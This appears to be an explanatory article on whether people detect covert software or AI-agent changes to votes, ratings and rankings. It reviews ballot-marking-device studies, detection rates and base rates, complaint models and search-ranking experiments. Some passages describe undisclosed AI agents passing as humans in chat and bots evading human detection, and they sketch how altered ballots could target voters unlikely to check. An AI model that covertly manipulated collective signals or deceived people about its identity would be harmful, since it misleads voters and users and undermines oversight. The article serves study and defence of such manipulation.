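# Can people detect when automated agents covertly change votes, ratings and rankings?

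## What a collective signal is and what it means to detect a change in it

A collective signal is a number, ranking or verdict computed from many people's inputs. Election totals, a hotel's average star rating, the order of posts on a discussion site, view counts, trending lists and opinion polls are all collective signals. People rely on them because nobody can inspect every hotel or read every post, and because a judgement from thousands of strangers seems hard for any one party to manipulate.

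Software can still alter a collective signal by running accounts that vote, rewriting votes already in the database, or reordering the list that readers see. The change is covert if nobody tells the people who rely on the signal. Simple scripts have made such changes for years. An AI agent is more capable. It is a software system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps, for example by running an account that posts, replies and votes. Coordinated accounts are accounts that act together under one controller while appearing independent.

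Whether people can detect covert changes depends a good deal on where the change happens and on what counts as detecting it.

### One vote, from click to screen

Reddit, a site where users submit and vote on links, is a convenient example because *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015) describes how its ranking worked in 2014. The details are now out of date, but most voting sites still have the same stages.

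A logged-in user clicks the up arrow on a post. The click is the input. The site's server then stores a record of it. Each user may vote up or down only once per post, as *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) describes, so the record has to tie the vote to an account. Next comes the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns individual inputs into the collective signal. Reddit computed a score, which was upvotes minus downvotes, and also a "hot score" that fixed the post's place within its topic community:

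log(u − d) − age / 750

Here u and d are the upvotes and downvotes, and age is the number of minutes since submission. With a base-10 logarithm, a post with 100 net votes that is 750 minutes old scores 2 − 1 = 1, the same as a brand-new post with 10 net votes. A tenfold lead in votes therefore offsets twelve and a half hours of age. The last stage is the display, the numbers and order that appear on the screen.

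Reddit practised "vote fuzzing", an anti-spam measure that made the visible vote counts differ from the stored ones, so that the operator of a voting bot could not easily tell whether the bot's votes still counted. This also made it harder for honest users to check the count. Stoddard had to transform the data extensively before using them. Sherwood News' *reddit is quietly changing the way its homepage works* reports that Reddit obscures its numbers in several ways because attempts to inflate them are so common.

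Hacker News, a similar site for programmers, ranked articles by dividing a power of the upvotes by a power of the article's age and multiplying the result by a penalty factor whose details it kept private. Stoddard judged that the penalties had little effect in most cases. But a reader who saw an article sink faster than expected from its votes and age could not tell whether the cause was a routine penalty or interference.

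### Where software can change the signal

Software can add inputs, alter recorded inputs, or change the rule or the display. In each case, an ordinary user has something different to compare the result against.

When the change consists of added inputs, such as votes from extra accounts, the server still stores and counts every vote correctly, and a user who checks her own vote finds it intact. To detect the extra votes, she needs a list of the people entitled to vote to compare with the votes cast. Elections have such a list, so *End-to-end verifiability* (Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues, 2015) can include "more votes than voters" among the visible signs that an election has gone wrong. *Dispute Resolution in Voting* (Basin, Radomirović and Schmid, 2020) points out that a person who didn't vote can also detect a ballot recorded in his name, provided the system links each ballot to a voter.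 Discussion sites have no list of eligible voters, so their users can only examine the accounts' names, histories and writing styles. Even a few added inputs can do harm. In a simulation of a review site, *Hijacking online reviews* (Fujisaki and Yang, 2026) found that a lone malicious reviewer did more harm with a few selective ratings than by rating everything, and that the harm was greatest where honest reviews were scarce.

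When software alters a recorded input, the person who made that input can compare the record with her memory or a receipt. For example, a ballot marking device lets a voter choose on a screen and then prints a paper ballot, which she can read before anyone counts it. She can check only her own vote this way and depends on other people to check theirs. Benaloh and colleagues describe the simplest remedy, a public board that shows every name beside every vote, so that each person can check her own line and anyone can add up the votes. This works, but it gives up the secret ballot. On a rating site, a user can usually reopen the page and see the four stars she gave, but this does not establish that the published average includes her rating as a four.

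A change to the rule or the display does not alter the inputs. To check for one fully, a user would need all the inputs and the exact rule, and would have to recalculate the result. In 2014 a Reddit user knew the rule but saw only fuzzed counts, and a Hacker News user could see the upvotes but not a secret factor in the rule. It is easier to compare the display with an earlier screenshot, a plain chronological list, or a friend's screen. Checking a friend's screen reveals a change aimed at one user, but not a change that everyone receives. A person reading reordered search results normally doesn't see the original order.

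Benaloh and colleagues divide election verification into three checks: whether the system captured the vote as the voter intended, whether the published record contains the vote as cast, and whether the tally follows from the record. Altered votes fail one of the first two checks, and a changed counting rule fails the third. Ballots added in the names of people who never voted can pass all three unless someone also asks those people whether they voted.

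A change made at one point of entry can later affect another. Stoddard looked at Hacker News articles that had entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes and within 30 minutes of submission. Some landed on the first page and some further down, depending on what else was in the list then. Articles that started on the first page finished with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for those that started on the second page and 4 for those on the third. So a covert change to the display can lead to real votes later the same day, and somebody who then inspects the stored votes will find that real people cast every one.

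### Noticing, attributing, proving

Suppose a shopper remembers a critical review at the top of a product page, and today it is gone. She may notice that something is off. Attribution is harder, because she has to identify the cause correctly. It could be coordinated accounts voting the review down, a moderator, a software fault, other shoppers' honest votes, or her own bad memory. Proof is different from both, because she has to convince somebody who never saw the page.

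Voting researchers have studied this problem most closely because the secret ballot makes it acute. Only the voter knows whether and how she voted. If she says the system recorded her ballot wrongly, nobody else can tell at first whether she is right, mistaken or lying. Basin and colleagues call this a dispute, and count it as resolved only when any third party can determine unambiguously who is right. This standard protects honest election authorities as well as voters, since invented complaints can discredit a sound election without changing any votes.

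*vVote* (2014) describes a practical case of this problem in a verifiable voting system. If a voter says that her printed receipt shows preferences she did not choose, officials cannot tell whether her vote was really altered or she is mistaken or annoyed. For failures of this kind, they also cannot tell whether the voting machine, the network or a server was at fault. The paper advises them to cancel the vote and let her vote again. A few such complaints do not justify taking the machine out of service, but a large number calls for an investigation. A voter who notices a real alteration can therefore correct her own vote, but the machine stays in use if few others complain.

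These achievements don't form a strict sequence from noticing to proof. Basin and colleagues treat every departure from the voting procedure as dishonesty by the authority, whether corruption or error caused it. Good evidence under their definition therefore proves that the authority failed without identifying whether a bug, a clerk or an intruder was responsible. The reverse is common online, where a reader correctly suspects that an account is automated but cannot prove it.

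Basin and colleagues require that the voter have her evidence by the end of the election. They show that a system can guarantee this only under strong assumptions, for example that certain messages never get lost.

### Detection rates, false alarms and base rates

The detection rate is the share of real changes that people or a monitor flag. It means little without the false alarm rate, the share of unaltered cases that they wrongly flag, because somebody who calls every account fake has a detection rate of 100%. Researchers also need to state the denominator, because the detection rate for altered ballots depends on whether they divide by all voters or only by those who looked at the printout. This distinction is central to *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (2020).

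Signal detection theory combines the two rates into one measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"). The idea is that every case, real or altered, produces some degree of suspicion in the observer, and that altered cases produce more of it on average. Plotted, the suspicions form two overlapping bell curves, and d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. In practice

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

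where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. If the two rates are equal, d′ is zero and the observer is guessing. The measure separates the ability to tell cases apart from mere readiness to accuse, which moves both rates up together.

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) placed undisclosed AI agents among the teammates of 786 people doing group tasks over text chat. Afterwards, they asked each person to label each teammate as an AI, a human or "not sure". Participants called 217 of 685 AI teammates AI, a detection rate of 31.7%. They also called 245 of 887 human teammates AI, a false alarm rate of 27.6%. These rates give a d′ of 0.117, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Reporting only that people spotted nearly a third of the hidden agents would be accurate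 but misleading, because they mistook human teammates for AI almost as often.

The remaining quantity is the base rate, the proportion of examined cases that involve manipulation. Its effect is larger than most people expect. For example, a site might have 10,000 accounts, of which 100 are covert agents. A reader who flags 60% of the agents and 20% of the humans has a d′ of about 1.1, far better than participants managed in the chat experiment.

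| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Humans | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |
| All accounts | 2,040 | 7,960 | 10,000 |

Of the 2,040 accounts she flags, only 60 (just under 3%) are agents, even though she is three times as likely to flag any given agent as any given human. For half of her flags to be right at the same detection rate, her false alarm rate would have to drop from 20% to about 0.6%. If a second reader of equal skill made fully independent errors, agents would still make up only about 8% of the accounts that both flagged. Readers who share the same notions of what a bot sounds like do not err independently, so the share would probably be lower.

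Experiments usually have a much higher proportion of fakes than this. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, analysed a five-day trial on a purpose-built social network where 80 of the 305 accounts were bots, a base rate of 26%. With the same skill as before, the reader from the table would flag 48 bots and 45 people there, so slightly more than half of the accounts she flagged would be bots. La Gatta and colleagues note that in earlier studies, typically fewer than half of the accounts that people flagged were bots. Such a figure must be corrected for the base rate before it is applied to a platform.

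The same arithmetic applies to automatic tools. Many studies of social bots took their counts from Botometer, a widely used bot detector. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) reports that close inspection of hundreds of accounts counted as bots in such studies found no bots. Human inspectors can miss a convincing bot, so some of the accounts may have been bots, but many would have to be for the original counts to be accurate.

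### How studies measure awareness

To calculate any of these rates, a researcher has to know who noticed a change. Usually the researcher has to ask, and people's answers depend on how the question is worded.

An open question avoids suggesting an answer to participants. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, had participants research two candidates on a mock search engine that favoured one of them, then asked whether anything about the search results had "bothered" them. Participants counted as aware only if they said yes and wrote a comment containing a word such as "biased" or "slanted". By that test, 8.1% were aware. The researchers call the measure a lower bound, and their data suggest that the true figure was well above it. In another version of the experiment, a banner told participants that the rankings favoured one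 candidate, yet the test classed only 21.5% of them as aware. Some of the rest will have missed the banner. Others presumably read it but were not bothered by the bias, or described it in words that the test did not count.

People also notice changes and say nothing. In "choice blindness" experiments, a researcher asks someone to pick one of two pictures, secretly swaps them, and asks for the reasons behind the choice. In the original study, participants objected in only 13% of the swapped trials, and psychologists concluded that they had not noticed the other swaps. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, repeated the procedure on a computer with 64 people while tracking their pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the participant said anything, and when the researchers later revealed the swaps and asked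 directly, participants often identified swaps they had not reported. The questionnaire offered them reasons for their silence, including that they thought they had pressed the wrong key, assumed the swap was part of the experiment, or did not care. The pupil response shows that something registered, but not that participants knew someone had switched the pictures, and some of the comparisons rest on few people (11 in one case).

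Asking people directly does not always get them to admit what they know either. In *Assessing the Adequacy of Postexperimental Inquiries in Deception Research* (Blackhart, Brown and colleagues, 2012), an accomplice told about half of 624 students before the session that the feedback they were about to receive would be false. When later asked what they had known, the students who had been told averaged 1.21 on a scale from 1 (no admission of prior information) to 5 (full admission), and the others averaged 1.10. A small reward and a computer form in place of an interviewer made people somewhat more forthcoming.

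Leading questions, by contrast, can overstate awareness, because people who learn that there was something to see may report having seen it. For this reason, *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?* did not ask participants whether they had seen the hidden words in its experiment. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* credits the psychologist Eriksen with an older objection, that a "yes, I noticed" may reflect how readily a person says yes more than what the person experienced. Researchers usually correct for this by asking the same question of a group whose signal nobody altered. That group's rate of yes answers is the false alarm rate, and only the excess over it in the group whose signal was altered counts as awareness.

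Even then, the level of awareness found depends on how it is measured. *In Search of an Integrative Method to Study Unconscious Processing* converted several awareness measures to d′ and found lower awareness with measures taken during the task than with those taken afterwards. Many of the measures correlated strongly, though, so a comparison between two groups who answered the same question is more reliable than any single percentage.

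Outside the laboratory there is often no survey, and a platform or election office points to the absence of complaints instead. That is much weaker evidence. A survey reaches people who would never have come forward, and the number of people asked is known. People complain only if they notice the change, blame the system rather than their own mistake, think complaining is worth the trouble, and find an office that will record the complaint. If one in ten affected people notices, and one in twenty of those complains, a change that affects 1,000 people produces five complaints, which an office could easily attribute to user error.

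## Do voters notice when their own vote is altered

A voter reading her own printed ballot is better placed to notice a covert change than almost anyone else who relies on votes, ratings or rankings. Unlike a traveller looking at a hotel's star rating, she made the choices herself a few minutes earlier, has the record in her hand, and can still ask for a new ballot.

Faulty or malicious software on a ballot marking device could show a voter's choices correctly on the screen and then print different ones. Because the paper itself would be wrong, a recount would not help, and a risk-limiting audit, which checks a sample of paper ballots against the reported result, would confirm the wrong winner. Unless live tests of the machines reveal the problem, voters have to catch it by reading the printout. In 2021 about 21% of American voters lived in places that used the devices, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution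 reported.

### A mock election with dishonest machines

*Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, 2020) reports the most realistic test so far. In the summer and autumn of 2019, the researchers set up a polling place in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They bought touchscreen voting machines on eBay, rewrote the software and attached printers. 241 adults voted on the first 13 contests from the city's 2018 midterm ballot, with the actual candidates. The researchers told them the study was about the usability of a new kind of voting machine.

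After voting in the last contest, each participant saw a review screen that listed their choices correctly. They then collected the printed ballot and carried it across the room to a scanner. On every printout, the software had changed one contest, chosen at random. Usually it could switch the vote to another candidate, delete it, or fill in a contest the participant had left blank.

The researchers measured awareness in three ways. An observer noted whether the participant looked at the paper for at least two seconds, and poll workers recorded whether she told them about a problem. In an exit survey, the researchers asked whether she had noticed anything odd about her ballot, and they counted her answer only if it correctly described the change.

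Ninety-one participants voted without any encouragement to check the printout. Only 40% of them looked at it, 7.8% identified the change in the survey, and 6.6% (six people) told a poll worker. With so few reports, the true reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. Whether the printout showed the full ballot or only a summary of the voter's choices made no significant difference. Participants noticed changes to prominent contests somewhat more often. When the software altered one of the top five contests, such as governor or US senator, five of 37 participants identified the change.

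Because the software altered every ballot, the experiment could not measure the false alarm rate, which is how often voters would have complained about a correct printout.

### Looking and finding

A voter can miss a change because she never reads the printout, or because she reads it and fails to spot the error. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* measures the two separately. If L is the share of voters who look and F is the share of those lookers who find a change, then the detection rate is

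d = L × F

In that experiment, 108 people in the Houston area voted from a list of candidates that the researchers had given them. Only 25 (23%) looked at the printout, but 19 of those (76%) found at least one change, for an overall detection rate of 17.6%. The paper concludes that most voters can detect changes but don't try to, which would make the problem one of motivation and instruction.

Two years later, the same Rice University laboratory tested only whether voters could detect errors. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022) told 64 participants before they voted that their job was to find any differences between the printout and their votes. The participants kept their candidate lists throughout and circled or highlighted any errors they found. Across 1,440 contests, they missed three errors and raised one false alarm, for an accuracy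 of 99.8%.

This number is easy to misread because most of the 1,440 contests were unaltered, so a participant who circled nothing would have averaged about 84%. The design implies that the researchers altered about 224 contests, of which participants caught 221, for a detection rate of about 98.7%. The false alarm rate was below 0.1%. Neither the length of the ballot nor the position of the changes affected the detection rate.

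In Ann Arbor, most voters who looked at the printout still did not report a problem. Of the 91 participants who received no encouragement, 36 looked and six reported a problem. In another group, a poll worker at the scanner reminded people that the paper was the official record of their vote, and 23 of 25 looked but only four reported a problem. F was roughly 17% in both groups, far below the 76% in Houston.

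The tasks differed in at least two ways that could explain the gap. Houston participants could check the printout against a written list, while most Ann Arbor participants had to remember what they had chosen. Kortum and colleagues acknowledge that the list "almost certainly" helped by removing the need for memory. Some Houston ballots also had 40% of their contests altered, and finding any one of the changes counted as success, while in Ann Arbor only one of 13 contests was changed. The evidence that voters can detect changes is therefore good for those who carry a list, know that there may be something to find, and take their time, but much weaker for those who glance over the paper from memory.

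Older experiments with fully electronic machines point the same way. In these, the software altered the review screen, the list of choices that a voter sees before casting her vote. Quesenbery, Chapman and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of the Literature on Voter Verification and Ballot Review*, collected the results:

| Study | Participants shown changes | Detected a change |
| --- | --- | --- |
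| Everett (2007) | 53 | 32% |
| Campbell and Byrne (2009) | 108 | 50% |
| Acemyan and others (2013) | 125 | 25% |
| Gilbert and others (2013) | 110 | 74% on screen, 90% including paper |

Everett told half her participants whom to vote for, and they detected changes 52% of the time. The other half chose for themselves and detected changes only 12% of the time. Campbell and Byrne added stronger instructions and highlighted any contest that appeared blank. Of their participants, 69% noticed a missing vote, but only 39% noticed a vote switched to another candidate. Voters have to remember their choice to notice a wrong name, but not to notice a blank contest. Gilbert's system, which did best, showed only four contests at a time and then let voters check again on paper.

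Everett also found that being able to review their votes on screen made 85% of her participants more confident that the machine would count those votes accurately. A review step can therefore reassure many voters without protecting them.

### What voters do in real polling places

People have less reason to care about a vote in a mock election, so they may check it less carefully than they would in a real one. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* therefore treats the share of people it found looking at their ballots as a lower bound. Researchers cannot ethically alter real ballots to find out how many voters would notice, but they can watch whether voters look at them.

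In May 2018, Richard DeMillo, Robert Kadel and Marilyn Marks watched 87 voters in a primary election in Gatlinburg, Tennessee. According to Princeton CITP's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand*, 47% put the printed card into the scanner without looking at it. The rest looked at their ballots, which had 18 contests, for an average of 3.9 seconds.

A much larger study covered more than 4,000 voters in 39 Georgia precincts on Election Day 2020. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 20% did not check their paper ballots, 31% looked for less than a second, 30% for between one and five seconds, and 19% for longer. Georgia's secretary of state, whose office commissioned the study, presented it as proof that the votes counted were the ones voters intended.

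The Tennessee voters who looked at their ballots did so too briefly to have checked the whole ballot. They spent about a fifth of a second per contest. The nearly perfect checkers in the 2022 experiment averaged 57 seconds for five contests and 226 seconds for 40, or about 11 and 6 seconds per contest. A voter who cares only about the presidential race can check that one name in a second or two.

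Quesenbery and colleagues report a more encouraging observation from a 2019 mock election for Los Angeles County's new voting system, where observers saw about half of the voters checking the printout. Those voters took around two minutes longer to vote than the others, which suggests careful reading. Los Angeles prints its ballots with separator lines and bold type, while the Tennessee cards were in single-spaced capitals, a design that a critic commenting on the Princeton post blamed for voters' short glances. In the Houston experiment, however, voters were equally likely to look at printouts in either style.

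On balance, evidence from real polling places gives little reason to think that higher stakes make voters look at their ballots much more often than the 40% who did in Ann Arbor. It is unknown whether those who look find more errors when the vote is real. The Ann Arbor mock elections could also mislead because the participants were far better educated than American voters in general and the ballot was nine months old. Across all the experiments there, people who said they had voted in the 2018 midterm caught changes 20% of the time, compared with 3% for the others, although the researchers did not establish that the difference was statistically significant.

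### Why people trust the printout

Chapman, Baumeister and Quesenbery (2024) watched 35 people in Boston, Los Angeles and Baltimore vote on one of three ballot marking devices and interviewed them afterwards. Their study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *How Voters Review and Verify Ballots*, did not alter any votes. Of the 34 people whose behaviour the researchers could classify, 11 checked the printout carefully, 10 checked it partially or quickly, and 13 did not check it.

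The interviews suggest that skipping the check made sense to the voters who skipped it. Many had already gone through the review screen carefully, and their experience of printers gave them no reason to expect the paper to differ from the screen. They worried about their own mistakes, which the screen had let them fix. Fewer than half knew that their vote counted only once they had cast the paper. Others thought the paper was a receipt or a backup of a vote already stored in the machine or "in the cloud". All three devices encouraged this misunderstanding by giving warnings before printing that made the review screen sound like the last chance to change anything.

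Participants' own mistakes in the study also provided a small natural test of the printout as a safeguard. Sixteen people made a mistake on the device, and 11 corrected it before printing. None of the other five corrected theirs after printing, though some may have known about the mistake and let it stand.

Voters may be more likely to check a printout that looks like a full ballot than one that summarises their choices. All ten users of a device that printed a full ballot with filled-in ovals checked the printout at least briefly, whereas nine of 15 users of a device that printed a summary list ignored it. However, the test site for the first device had a strong tradition of hand-marked ballots, so its users may have checked the printout because they recognised it as a ballot.

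### Accepting an altered answer

People who rely on memory often miss changes to a ballot, even when they read it. DeMillo and colleagues stopped voters outside a polling place near Chattanooga, showed each one an unmarked ballot and asked whether it was the one they had just used. In some copies, the researchers had replaced the candidates for one office with candidates from another district. Of the 39 people shown an altered ballot, 22 accepted it as their own, and eight of the 59 shown a correct ballot rejected it, according to Quesenbery and colleagues. These rates imply a d′ of about 0.9, which is better than guessing but far below the d′ of more than 5 for the people who compared two lists in 2022.

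The same critic objected that the researchers had measured neither how long people looked at the ballot nor how long ago they had voted, and that voters had reason to ignore some of the altered contests. The test also asked people to recognise the ballot rather than their own choices. Still, eight mistaken rejections show that honest voters can also misremember and raise a false alarm.

The choice blindness experiments that swap pictures have a political version, in which people may defend an answer they never gave. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, surveyed Swedish voters during a close general election on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. The researchers used sleight of hand to alter each person's answers so that they matched the opposite camp, then asked participants to explain the altered answers.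 Participants detected no more than 22% of the alterations, and 92% accepted the altered overall score as their own. Afterwards, 48% were willing to consider switching coalition, while polls at the time found at most 10% of voters open to a switch.

An opinion on a policy question is easier to misremember than the name of a preferred candidate, so these rates do not apply to ballots. Some participants may also have noticed an alteration without saying so, as pupil measurements suggest some did in the picture experiments. The finding is more relevant to opinion polls, where respondents who later see their recorded answers may not object to altered ones.

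In Ann Arbor, five of the 44 participants who mentioned a discrepancy in the survey thought they might have caused it themselves. One saw a vote for a member of Congress on the paper, did not remember casting it, and thought they might have forgotten. Party labels helped some people rule out their own error. Of the 105 participants who had voted for a single party throughout, 15 noticed the change, and six of those wrote that they noticed because a candidate was from the wrong party.

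### Signs, reminders and lists

Bernhard and colleagues also tested six ways of getting voters to check their ballots. Each group saw one sign or heard one spoken message, and two groups also received a written list of candidates to vote for.

| What voters received | People | Looked at printout | Identified change in survey | Told a poll worker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 91 | 40% | 7.8% | 6.6% |
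| Sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 3% | 7% |
| Reminder at check-in | 30 | 47% | 13% | 7% |
| At the scanner: "the paper ballot is the official record" | 25 | 92% | 16% | 16% |
| At the scanner: "Have you carefully reviewed each selection?" (shortened) | 31 | 39% | 19% | 13% |
| Slate, then the "official record" message | 13 | 100% | 38% | 38% |
| Slate, then the "carefully reviewed" question | 21 | 95% | 71% | 86% |

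The sign had no measurable effect, and 11 of the 30 people in that group never noticed it. Before introducing its new machines in 2020, Georgia planned to put up signs reminding voters to check their choices, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. A reminder at check-in came too early to help much. The messages at the scanner worked better, probably because they interrupted people who were holding the paper and thought they had finished. Some still resisted, including one participant who, when asked about reviewing the printout, replied, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right."

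In the Houston experiment, combining spoken reminders before and after voting with written ones on the machine raised the share of people who looked from 2% to 44%.

Only the last row of the table shows a statistically significant rise in reporting, and it is based on 21 people, 18 of whom told a poll worker. The slate's benefit also depended on voters following it. Of the 34 people in the two slate groups, 26 voted exactly as directed, and 73% of them noticed the change. The other eight departed from the slate in at least five contests each, and only one of them noticed.

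Real voters would not carry a slate like this one, which the researchers generated at random with an even mix of parties. Participants may also have checked closely because they had been assigned to follow it. A list that a voter writes for herself should serve the same purpose, and she would care more about the names on it, but Bernhard and colleagues did not test one. They recommend personal lists only tentatively, because a discarded list can reveal how someone voted, and another person could demand to see it as proof that the voter followed orders.

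Checking also takes time. The groups given extra instructions took an average of 83 seconds between printing and scanning, compared with 50 seconds for those without. Kortum and colleagues propose a separate checking station between the voting machine and the ballot box, which would give voters space to read and make checking an expected step. *Check it to Protect it* (2025) uses mock elections with 60 Rice University undergraduates to study what makes voters check.

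### How many complaints an attack would cause

Not every voter has to catch an error, because officials may investigate and protect everybody else's vote if enough people complain. Bernhard and colleagues built a simple model of how many complaints to expect.

Suppose voters cast n ballots and the leading candidate wins by a margin m, written as a fraction of all ballots. Moving one vote from the leader to the runner-up closes the gap by two votes, so an attacker must successfully switch n·m/2 ballots to erase the lead. But some voters notice and get a corrected ballot. If the detection rate is d, only a fraction 1 − d of the altered ballots survive, and the attacker has to alter

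n·m / (2(1 − d))

ballots in total. A fraction d of these produce a complaint. Dividing by n gives the share of all voters who complain:

a = m·d / (2(1 − d))

Better detection therefore helps in two ways, because a larger share of the altered ballots leads to complaints and the attacker has to alter more ballots. The results below are for an election with 100,000 voters and a margin of 0.5%, or 500 votes.

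| Detection rate | Ballots altered | Complaints | Share of voters who complain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.6% (no encouragement) | 268 | 18 | 0.018% |
| 14% (prominent contests) | 291 | 41 | 0.041% |
| 86% (slate and question) | 1,786 | 1,536 | 1.5% |

Doubling the detection rate, d, from 6.6% to 14% adds only 23 complaints, because the complaint rate grows with the odds of detection, d/(1 − d), which rise steeply only when d is high. The paper gives 0.039% for the middle row because it uses the unrounded detection rate of five in 37.

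Rearranging the formula shows how well voters must check for complaints to reach a level a* at which officials act:

d > 2a* / (m + 2a*)

At the same 0.5% margin, a threshold of 0.1% of voters requires a detection rate of about 29%. A threshold of 1%, which officials might want before a step as drastic as rerunning the election, requires 80%. Two of the Ann Arbor groups, both with slates, exceeded the 29% rate, and only one of them exceeded 80%.

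Voters need to catch a smaller share of altered ballots where few people use ballot marking devices. In Maryland, most voters marked paper by hand and only 1.8% used a device. An attacker would have to make all the changes on that small group's ballots, and a detection rate of 6.7% would be enough for 1% of the group to complain. If the number of device users is less than half the winning margin, altering their ballots cannot change the result.

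The model optimistically assumes that every voter who notices a change complains and that the attacker picks ballots at random. Software that could predict which voters were unlikely to check would prompt fewer complaints.

Even a low detection rate can produce many complaints in a large election. In Georgia in 2020, Joe Biden won by fewer than 12,000 votes out of about 5 million. Reversing that margin would take about 6,000 successful switches, and at a detection rate of 6.6%, roughly 400 voters would complain. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found no reports of incorrectly printed ballots in that election. This is meaningful evidence against a large misprinting attack, provided that complaints at individual polling places would have reached someone who could add them up. Bernhard and colleagues recommend tracking complaints centrally because a few hundred spread across a state would look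 like isolated mistakes to most poll workers.

### What a complaint can establish

*Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* cites an argument by the computer scientist Dan Wallach that one voter who catches a misprint is enough for officials to act, because they can then isolate the machine and examine it. Bernhard and colleagues expect some mistaken complaints even when every machine works, and they note that a forensic examination cannot rule out an attack that left no digital traces.

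A complaint alone cannot settle the kind of dispute that Basin and colleagues describe, because the paper ballot shows what the machine printed, not what the voter touched on the screen. Honest mistakes are common. In the NIST study, which involved no dishonest software, five of the 35 voters cast machine-printed ballots that did not match their intentions. Acting on only a few complaints would also make invented ones more effective. If one voter in 1,000 wrongly blamed the machine, an election with 100,000 voters would produce 100 false complaints, more than five times the 18 that a real attack would cause at the lowest detection rate.

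Complaints are stronger evidence when they describe the same error. WHYY's *Voting machines in one Pennsylvania county flip votes for judges* (2023) reported that in November 2023, voters in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, noticed that printouts had swapped their "yes" and "no" votes on whether to keep two judges. The fault affected all of the county's 300 or more machines, but only people who had voted "yes" for one judge and "no" for the other could see it. The state's election department still knew about it before 9 a.m. on election day, according to Armchair Lehigh Valley's *In Norco, ‘clerical error’ reverses votes in ballot printouts*.

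Voters in a Pennsylvania county caught a real misprint that official testing had missed. Walker (2024), in *Missing voting machine documents raise concern about Pa. county’s testing processes*, explains that the county had never tried a test ballot with one "yes" and one "no". This was an easy case, though, because the error was identical on every machine, nothing concealed it, and the manufacturer soon admitted a programming mistake. Nobody knows how many affected voters looked at the printout and missed the error.

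Voters also could not tell whether the misprint affected the count. On election day, the county executive said that officials would switch the votes back during tabulation. Walker later reported that the count had been right all along, because the machines read the ballot's barcode, which was correct, and not the printed text. Voters could not have detected the reverse error, correct text with a wrong barcode, by reading their ballots.

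## Do users notice when a list or feed is reordered

To notice that search results or a social media feed have been reordered, a reader would need to know the order the site would otherwise have shown her. Examining the items one at a time doesn't help, because each is genuine and only the order has changed. She also has no memory to compare the list with, unlike a voter, who can check a printed ballot against choices she made a few minutes earlier.

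Users can detect some changes to a display by comparing it with a friend's screen or an earlier screenshot, but neither comparison helps much with a personalised feed that brings new posts every hour. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a guide to running experiments on feeds, uses the word "inventory" for all the posts that a ranking algorithm considers for a given user. Researchers and other outsiders normally see only the posts that the algorithm has already selected. X, formerly Twitter, has published parts of its ranking code, but the code relies on unpublished machine learning models to score each post, so a user who read all of it still might not know what her feed should have looked like.

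### Knowing that a ranking exists

In the early 2010s, many users did not know that their feeds were ranked. Epstein and colleagues, who reviewed the research in 2017, report that most Facebook users in early studies seemed entirely unaware that an algorithm ordered their News Feed. In a 2012 Pew Research Center survey, 66% of search engine users called search engines a fair and unbiased source of information.

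People are probably more aware now that algorithms rank their feeds. X, for example, offers an algorithmic "For You" feed alongside a chronological one, so anyone who switches between them can see that someone chose the order. But a person who knows that an algorithm ranks her feed can still fail to notice when someone changes the ranking. To find out whether people notice, researchers have to control the order themselves.

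### The mock search engine

The best-known experiment is in Epstein and Robertson (2015), *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*. They built a mock search engine called Kadoodle, which looked and worked much like Google, and filled it with five pages of real search results, 30 in total, about the 2010 Australian election. The candidates for prime minister were Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. Most of the American participants had barely heard of either, which made them similar to undecided voters.

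Participants read short biographies, said whom they would vote for, researched the candidates on Kadoodle for up to 15 minutes, and then voted again. Everyone had access to the same 30 pages. One group saw the results most favourable to Gillard first and those most favourable to Abbott last. A second group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither.

Epstein and Robertson measured the effect with a quantity they call vote manipulation power, or here simply the vote shift. Let x be the number of people in the two biased groups who preferred the favoured candidate before searching, and x′ the number who did so afterwards. Then

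vote shift = (x′ − x) / x

In the first experiment, 8 of the 34 people in the pro-Gillard group preferred Gillard at the start, and 23 of the 34 in the pro-Abbott group preferred Abbott, so x was 31. After the search, the numbers were 22 and 24, so x′ was 46. The vote shift was 15/31, or 48.4%. Nearly all of it came from the pro-Gillard group.

The researchers then tried to make the bias less obvious by moving one result that favoured the other candidate onto the first page. To test awareness, they asked participants an open-ended question about whether anything had bothered them. Epstein and colleagues reused this test in their 2017 paper.

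| Experiment | Participants | First page of results | Showed awareness | Vote shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Diego, 1 | 102 | All for one candidate | 25% | 48.4% |
| San Diego, 2 | 102 | One opposing result | 15% | 63.3% |
| San Diego, 3 | 102 | One opposing result, placed higher | 0% | 36.7% |
| United States, online | 2,100 | Same as San Diego, 3 | 8.6% | 37.1% |

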